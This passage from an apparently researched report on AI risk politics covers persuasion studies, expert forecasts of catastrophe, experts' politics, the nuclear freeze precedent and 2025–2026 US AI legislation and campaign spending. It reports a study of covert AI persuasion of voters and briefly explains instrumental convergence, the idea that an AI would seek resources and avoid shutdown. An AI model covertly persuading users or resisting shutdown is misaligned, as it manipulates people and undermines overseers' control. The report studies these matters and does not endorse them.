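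A field experiment on television advertising had a similar result. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded the Texas governor's re-election campaign to randomize when its advertisements began in different parts of the state. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences in the week they aired, but the effect had mostly faded a week later. Dennis Chong and Druckman found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that people who hear competing messages at different times tend to give the latest one the most weight, though those who form firm opinions when they first hear about an issue are harder to persuade afterwards.

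The newest evidence suggests that repetition does little to make up for this decay. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) enrolled 4,423 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota on a platform where they talked to an AI system. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, far more exposure than any survey experiment provides. The covert persuasion hardly changed their political views. About 81% answered the final questionnaire, and this share was the same across versions of the platform.

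The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand took part. Those who did were more politically engaged and more Democratic than the average voter, and engaged people tend to have settled opinions. Views about AI regulation may be easier to change than views about the parties, because fewer people have had time to settle them. They may also be easier to change back, since someone persuaded by one message has little reason to resist the next. Supporters hear a party leader's cue for years, from politicians, news programmes and friends. No survey experiment reproduces that, so these results probably underestimate the influence of party leaders and overestimate the effect of a single well-chosen message.

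## What experts fear, and whether their politics matter

Few citizens can judge how likely a nuclear war or a runaway AI system is, so warnings about catastrophe usually rest on expert opinion. But experts have political loyalties too, and academics tend to lean left. Hardly any survey about catastrophe has reported experts' politics, but the available evidence gives little support to the idea that politics decides which dangers they fear. If it did, their rankings would be a poor guide for governments, and conservatives would have good reason to discount them.

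### How expert elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect probability judgements from specialists or forecasters. Researchers use it when they can't count past cases, as with human extinction. They define an event precisely and ask each person how likely it is to happen by a set date. They usually report the median, or middle answer, because a few extreme answers can't distort it.

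Some participants are specialists in the danger being assessed. Others are superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting contests. Specialists know the subject, but often no one has checked their forecasts. Superforecasters' accuracy has been measured, but on questions that were settled within a year or two.

The best-known project to collect forecasts about human survival is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split about evenly between experts and superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the tournament offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

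A tournament can't reward accuracy on questions about 2100 until 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described this slow feedback as a basic weakness of tournaments on extreme risks. The organisers partly solved the problem by rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would say, but that is different from stating your own opinion. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise a report on a newer project in 2025 because the report had misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind.

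That project is LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month, and superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. LEAP collects written reasons as well as numbers, but it is a repeated survey, not a debate between teams.

The third common method is to email a questionnaire to thousands of researchers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and the median answer to a question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one participant, Tim van Erven, said he regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen.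 Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that such surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In summer 2024 they instead asked 4,260 AI researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common.

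The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening, just as many voters who expect AI to cause extinction don't name it as a top issue. O'Donovan and colleagues take their result as a corrective to the emphasis on existential risk, but they in effect asked researchers to rank their concerns, so the result can't show how many fear extinction.

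### Which threats experts put first

The institute's report on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives median estimates of the chance that, by 2100, each cause will kill everyone or will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The expert figure for each cause comes from specialists in that field, while the figure for all causes combined comes from all the experts.

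| Cause | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Over 10% killed: experts | Over 10% killed: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 20% | 9.05% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. The experts ranked engineered pathogens second, while the superforecasters ranked nuclear war second. The order also depends on the size of the disaster. Nuclear war could kill billions through famine but would probably leave survivors, so it ranks higher as a cause of disasters that kill at least 10% of people, where the superforecasters put it ahead of AI.

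The experts rated every risk higher, by a factor of about 8 for AI, 7 for nuclear war and 100 for engineered pathogens. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, barely changed either side's estimates.

Later events haven't shown whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical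 Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy over 75.

The tournament is now more than four years old and predates ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer estimates, which LEAP collected in May and June 2026. Forecasters considered a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and another where it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the experts' median chances that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

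| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Experts therefore rank AI first partly because they expect it to improve quickly, and someone who expects slow progress could reasonably worry more about other things.

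LEAP didn't collect separate figures on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, so there is no 2026 ranking to compare with the one from 2022. Such a ranking may also be getting harder to make. Some forecasters argued that AI is now part of every route to catastrophe, while others thought the dangers without AI were large enough to count separately. An engineered pandemic that began with advice from an AI system, for example, would count as both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic. In a 2025 study by the institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

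### Climate change and population

The tournament included questions about future temperatures and other aspects of climate change, but none about the chance that it will kill everyone. The best-known comparison comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years is 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are his own judgements, though many people cite them as if they were measurements.

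ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 research review, *Extinction of the human species*, reaches similar conclusions with fewer numbers. It reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider direct extinction from climate change very unlikely, and that Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Warming could also make other threats worse. Nuclear war appears unlikely to kill everyone directly, but it would leave the survivors less able to cope with anything else. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible way for natural pandemics alone to cause extinction.

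Population decline barely appears in expert lists. It was not among the causes in the tournament's questions, and Ord gives no separate estimate for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions population twice, in passing. One mention is that some chemicals may be reducing fertility, though ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it premature to call them extinction threats. The other sets the old fear that population growth would bring down civilisation beside research suggesting that world population will peak and begin to fall this century, but doesn't treat the fall as a danger.

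The omission is defensible if the question is about extinction. Birth rates change over decades, so societies have time to respond, and a shrinking population could stabilise long before it reached zero. But most people who worry about birth rates or migration fear damage to their country, which the experts' question leaves out.

### Experts beside the public

In polls that allow one answer, the American public puts nuclear war first and AI near the bottom, roughly the reverse of the experts' order for extinction. The widest disagreement is over climate change, which half of Democrats choose first and Ord ranks near the bottom. Part of the disagreement may arise because the poll questions are about what concerns people most, not what could kill everyone. For disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI, which is closer to the public's order.

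Whether experts or the public worry more about AI depends on the question. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In surveys that ask people to rate risks and benefits, the public usually sounds more worried. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic AI experts in Germany saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public across a long list of possible uses. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier official survey. Experts may think a serious accident is likely and still believe the technology is worth having.

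### Who has asked experts about their politics?

No published elicitation described here can show whether left-leaning experts give higher odds of catastrophe than right-leaning ones. Neither the tournament nor LEAP has published forecasts broken down by party or ideology. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers by gender, employer and belief that human-level AI is inevitable, but not by politics. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes questions on party identification and approval of President Biden, but its main comparison is between American voters and AI experts, not between Democratic and Republican experts.

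Two surveys of AI researchers did record ideology, though neither was about extinction. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, mainly about whether AI systems could be conscious. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right):

| Position | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
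| Far left (0–1) | 13% | 20% |
| Moderately left (2–4) | 56% | 25% |
| Centre (5) | 14% | 18% |
| Moderately right (6–7) | 14% | 18% |
| Far right (8–10) | 3% | 19% |

About 70% of the researchers were left of centre and 16% were right of centre. They were also less likely than the public to be on the far left, so the typical AI researcher is a moderate who leans left. Only 45% of the sample lived in North America and about half were originally from Asia, and "left" means different things in different countries. Only 6% of the people invited took part, and about a fifth of those did not answer the question about politics.

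The team tested whether political views predicted the main answers, but those answers were opinions about AI consciousness, and the paper treats the analysis as exploratory. Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed US researchers who had published on AI. A later paper from the project considered whether ideology, deference to scientific authority and news use influenced how 2,352 scientists saw AI. Scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk, but scientists saw more benefit, and 41% of them expected both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The questions covered AI's effects on society, so the answers can't establish how politics affects forecasts of catastrophe.

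O'Shaughnessy and colleagues partly test the role of cultural worldview. Besides the American adults described earlier, they surveyed 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. These workers held more nuanced views than the public and were more supportive of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it. They know more about AI than most people, though few would call them experts on its dangers.

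### What older research on scientists found

Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste and other environmental risks for *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Life scientists saw greater danger in nuclear power and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Regardless of field, those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw more risk than those who worked for federal bodies or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

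So scientists who could all read the same research reached different judgements, which varied with their field and employer. But these can affect a scientist's judgement whatever their politics. A biologist may worry about radiation because it damages living tissue, and a consultant may play it down because they work for the nuclear industry.

Stuart Carlton and colleagues measured values more directly in *The climate change consensus extends beyond climate scientists* (2015), a survey of nearly 700 physical and biological scientists at large American universities. About 92% thought humans were contributing to rising temperatures. The few who disagreed differed from the rest in their cultural and political values, and also in their views on basic facts, such as the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate.

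That result suggests that values influence some scientists, but where the evidence was strong, nearly all of them agreed, and values could explain only the exceptions. Forecasts of extinction have no such evidence behind them, so experts have to guess, and their values can influence them more. The missing data on their politics therefore matters more here than it would for climate science.

### Politics, professional habit or choice of career

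Political sorting is only one possible reason experts fear some dangers more than others. Specialists may also exaggerate the danger they study because they think about it all day and because their funding and status depend on it. Or they may have chosen to study it because they already feared it.

The experts' ranking doesn't seem to follow party lines. They put AI first, and the literature ranks climate change low as a direct cause of extinction, an order that matches neither party's. If the tournament's experts leaned left, as AI researchers do, and shared their party's fears, they should have been unusually alarmed by climate change and relaxed about AI, which in 2022 still worried Republicans more than Democrats. This evidence is indirect, since experts on the left might still give higher estimates for every threat.

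Professional habit can't explain AI's place at the top either, because superforecasters, who mostly have no stake in any of these fields, also ranked it first as an extinction risk. Professional habit could explain why experts put engineered pathogens second, since their estimate came from specialists in biological risks and was a hundred times the superforecasters' estimate. In other cases, people close to a technology tend to be less afraid of it. Barke and Jenkins-Smith's physicists and engineers worried less about nuclear waste than the biologists did, and AI researchers are more positive about AI than the public is.

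This suggests a distinction between people who build a technology and people who study its dangers. AI engineers and AI safety researchers are both "AI experts", but only the safety researchers chose their job because of the risk. About four in ten of the tournament's experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about one in ten of the superforecasters. Extinction risk is one of the movement's main causes. Organisers also found it hard to recruit experts willing to commit months to the exercise, and those who accepted were presumably more interested in catastrophe than their colleagues.

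Career choice therefore seems the best supported of the three explanations, but it doesn't make the experts wrong. People may go into AI safety because they have understood an argument that others haven't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Learning these arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

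Ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the whole disagreement either. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but their views remained far apart.

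These explanations would not be hard to separate. An expert survey could ask all participants about their party, ideology and worldview, and ask specialists about every danger, not just the one they study. If politics matters, left-wing and right-wing specialists in the same field should give different odds. Following students from before they choose a speciality would show whether the fear or the training came first.

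### What a left-leaning profession does to trust

Even if politics doesn't affect experts' judgement, it may affect who listens to them. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, published in January 2026, reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans are at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest. In April 2020 the figures were 91% and 85%, so the gap has grown from 6 points to 25. Nearly all of that growth came by December 2021, as Republican confidence fell by 22 points, and the gap has been about the same since.

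Scientists can't have moved far to the left in those twenty months, so their politics alone don't explain the fall. Disputes over lockdowns, masks and vaccines, and what party leaders said about them, better explain the timing. Scientists may have been easier to cast as opponents because they already leaned left, but the polls can't show that.

The gap between the parties is wider among graduates. Among Democrats, 56% of graduates and 37% of non-graduates have a great deal of confidence in scientists. Few Republicans do, with or without a degree.

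Distrust on the right extends beyond subjects that threaten business. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* reports that conservatives trusted even industrial chemists and petroleum geologists less than liberals did. The gap was widest for climate scientists, virologists and environmental scientists. The researchers also tried five short messages to raise conservatives' trust, and none worked.

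When 3,700 Americans rated invented profiles of academics, they found politically neutral scientists the most credible. Scientists lost credibility as their posts became more political in either direction, most of all among readers with opposing politics. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) reports an experiment in which Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal less and were less willing to read its articles about vaccines.

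Many Republicans would rather scientists stayed out of policy debates. In Pew's 2024 survey, 67% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in them, according to Good Faith Media's *Public trust in scientific community remains divided along partisan lines*. An AI researcher who campaigns for a law therefore starts at a disadvantage with Republicans, whatever the law contains.

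Distrust of AI scientists has so far been less partisan than distrust of other scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a national panel of Americans between 2023 and 2025, found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they expected AI to have unintended consequences. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*, political ideology explained only 2–7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists and 17–20% for scientists in general. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also found that the parties differed over trust in scientists but had not polarised over AI.

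Both sets of interviews predate most of 2026, when Democrats became clearly more worried than Republicans about AI's risks. A conservative who hears a warning about AI is unlikely to know that 70% of AI researchers lean left, and at present has little reason to wonder about researchers' politics. That could change if the best-known experts became associated with one party's AI bill, as climate scientists have with Democratic climate policy.

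## Coalitions in practice: nuclear arms control and AI legislation

People can tell a pollster that a danger is serious without giving anything up, but a politician who acts on one may have to defy the president, anger donors or share credit with the other party. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is a useful precedent for AI legislation because both have had broad public support and faced a Republican president who wanted to build faster than a rival. The campaign also ended long enough ago that we can see which of its results lasted.

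### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, voters in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts supported a nuclear freeze. In autumn 1982, about a third of the American electorate could vote on one. Nine of the ten states with a referendum approved it, and about 60% of voters were in favour.

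The nuclear freeze campaign drew support across party and religious lines. Edward Kennedy, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, led it in the Senate. The Roman Catholic Church endorsed it, as did the United Methodists and other large Protestant churches, while the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell bought newspaper advertisements attacking it. In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 votes to 9. Seven Republicans voted in favour despite President Reagan's opposition, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*.

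The full House was much more closely divided. On 5 August 1982 it voted 204 to 202 for a substitute by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, that replaced the freeze with a call for negotiated reductions (text in Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). Democrats gained 26 House seats that November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Supporters had gained 76 votes, about three times as many as the new seats could explain. The referendums probably persuaded some members, but the resolution had also become easier to support. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's allies had added a condition under which any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed by a deadline. The resolution was not binding, and its final version, summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, also allowed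 the United States to go on modernising and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement.

Some Republicans must have voted yes, because the House had fewer than 278 Democrats, but most opponents were Republicans. According to Illinois Issues (1983), the only member of the Illinois delegation to break with his party was William Lipinski, a Chicago Democrat who voted no. The 278 votes in favor were seven short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

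The Senate stopped the freeze before it could be vetoed. Only 34 of the 100 senators supported it in March 1983, according to the newspaper report *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. On 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to table Kennedy's version, setting it aside without a vote on its merits (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). Republicans held 55 seats, so at least three Democrats voted to table it. The Democrats then put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states. Journalists lost interest, and the freeze campaign merged with another peace group in 1987.

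Public support had been less firm than the referendums suggested. Most Americans favoured a freeze, but not one that left the Soviet Union ahead, which Reagan said it would do. Opinion on AI has a similar weakness. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

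### The arms treaties and what outlasted them

In April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, Reagan began saying in public that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. The freeze campaigners had hoped that a freeze would be followed by this kind of agreement.

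People still disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. Gorbachev acknowledged that antiwar organisations had influenced his thinking. But Reagan already feared nuclear war, and he believed an arms race would force Soviet leaders to negotiate because their economy couldn't sustain it. His build-up and the protests happened at the same time, so it's impossible to say what either would have achieved alone.

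The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so a treaty needs support from both parties in most years. The main American–Russian agreements on long-range and intermediate-range weapons since the late 1970s fared very differently:

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Carter (Democrat), 1979 | None | Never took effect |
| INF | Reagan (Republican), 1987 | 93–5 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
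| START I | George H. W. Bush (Republican), 1991 | 93–6 | Expired in 2009 |
| START II | George H. W. Bush (Republican), 1993 | 87–4 | Never took effect |
| New START | Obama (Democrat), 2010 | 71–26 | Expired in 2026 |

Republican presidents' treaties passed almost unanimously, including START II, which the Senate approved while Bill Clinton was president. Only 13 Republican senators voted for Obama's treaty, and all 26 votes against it were Republican. The Senate never voted on Carter's treaty, which lost any remaining chance when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Party cues would produce this pattern, since Republican senators could trust a Republican president not to concede too much and Democrats mostly wanted arms control anyway. Five treaties are a small sample, though, and the Cold War ended partway through the period they cover.

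The INF Treaty outlasted three changes of party in the White House. President Trump withdrew from it two years after a fourth, following years of American complaints that Russia was breaking it. By then the two countries had already destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Agreements that led to the destruction of weapons had a lasting effect even when a later government abandoned them, unlike the freeze resolution, which required nobody to do anything.

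### Left and right against a moratorium

The first major vote in Congress on AI was about who should regulate it. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to the party's leaders in Congress to object. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, led the effort to remove the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

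That margin exaggerates how far senators agreed about AI. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would fail. Others wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or musicians' rights, and some objected in principle to Washington overruling the states. Senators could vote for removal without agreeing on what to do about AI, or even on whether it was dangerous.

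Two more alliances that autumn dealt directly with the danger. In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. In October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

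None of those three signatories held elected office, and signing a statement commits a person to much less than voting for a law. But the alliance continued. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described the backlash against AI as still creating "strange bedfellows" in September 2026. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, leads the left wing of the Democratic coalition.

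### The state laws

Three large states have passed laws on the most advanced AI systems, and Democrats govern all three. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so the vote could have split almost entirely along party lines.

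New York's RAISE Act had much wider support. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, are Democrats, as is Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in December 2025. But the Senate had passed it that June by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats had 41 seats in the Senate and 103 in the Assembly, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. The version that takes effect in January 2027 requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours.

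Illinois's SB 315 is the strictest of the three. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it in July 2026. Democrats hold about two-thirds of the seats in each chamber of the legislature, so the bill didn't need Republican votes to pass.

The New York votes are the best evidence that Republican legislators will support rules for advanced AI when Democrats propose them. State legislators may have found this easier than members of Congress did, because the president had not yet taken a strong position on state laws and they had less to fear from him.

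### The push to override the states

Opponents of state regulation tried again to block state AI laws within months of the 99–1 vote. Republican leaders in the House failed to add an override to the annual defence bill in late 2025, and in December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht argued that with the order David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made a promise that his allies would have to fulfil in 2026.

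The order divided Republicans from one another as well as from Democrats. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* argued that the order defied voters in Republican and Democratic states, "from California to South Dakota". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed his own AI rules the same month.

The most ambitious attempt at a compromise came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would set national rules and override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic,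 xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Unions and consumer groups opposed it because it would suspend state protections, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan then broke the package into smaller pieces. On 23 July they and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks, with lighter duties for smaller companies. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the act as drawn from the earlier draft. The aim was still to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The House Science Committee also approved a bill from Obernolte to give the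 federal AI standards office a basis in law (*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Roll Call, 2026).

AI bills have won committee approval more easily than a vote in the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the floor by 17 September. The House did pass a bill that week encouraging utilities to charge data centres for the full cost of new power. A committee had approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, on the same subject, in July. *House committee approves data center energy bill* (Davidson, 2026) called it Congress's first major bipartisan effort on data centres' energy use. Members of both parties would rather be on record about electricity bills than about catastrophic risk, and they have good reason to, given the polls.

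By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any of the state laws, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect within weeks.

### The industry's proposals and the charge of capture

Some of the pressure for federal rules came from people who build AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as did Elon Musk.

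In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. It would let the government block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself, usually by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. Sacks has a point about the risk, because Anthropic can afford auditors that a small company can't. But the duties in a bill like the FRONTIER Act grow with a developer's size, so large companies would bear most of the burden. A company that wanted to get ahead of its rivals would also be unlikely to propose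 a law that lets the government stop that company's training runs.

The accusation may matter more as a party cue. It gives Republicans who distrust big technology companies a reason to oppose regulating those companies. It also lets these Republicans dismiss the danger as a sales pitch, much as solution aversion would predict.

### What campaign money bought

Super PACs are groups that spend money on elections without giving it directly to candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million up to 6 November 2026. Groups opposed to strict regulation spent $27.9 million, and those in favour of more regulation spent $44.4 million.

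The main industry network, Leading the Future, took $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It wants one federal law to replace the states' rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the opposing Public First network, which backs binding rules because it thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaign against AI companies' political power. Gage separates them from the safety movement because they are mainly concerned with who controls AI. Trackers that label their spending "pro-safety" along with Public First's therefore overstate how much money went to people worried about catastrophe.

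Political spending on AI doesn't yet follow party lines. Both big networks supported candidates of both parties, through separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, who will represent San Francisco in Congress. Its Republicans lost, except for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican challenger, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

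It is hard to tell from the results whether the money worked. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans would have done well without spending anything. Gage reports that all eleven targets of the two groups hostile to AI companies lost, but the Ohio senator Jon Husted was on both lists. The groups therefore targeted only ten people, nine of them Republicans in a bad year for the party.

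Leading the Future did badly even allowing for the year. Gage counts three competitive races that it entered and lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the newsletter Transformer, counts only one, the South Carolina Senate race. There the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". The network had spent at least $3.2 million supporting Graham. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result.

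### Was it an AI election?

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victory. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls AI a newly prominent issue and reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the result partly to anxiety about technology. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests.

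The Argument's survey, in which few voters named AI as a top issue, is better evidence of how AI compares with other concerns than the NBC exit poll taken a few months later. In the exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, which seems to support the first view. But the question asked for a rating, and it combined a technology with the buildings that house it. Hashim is probably right that AI helped Democrats at the margin and that most votes were decided by something else.

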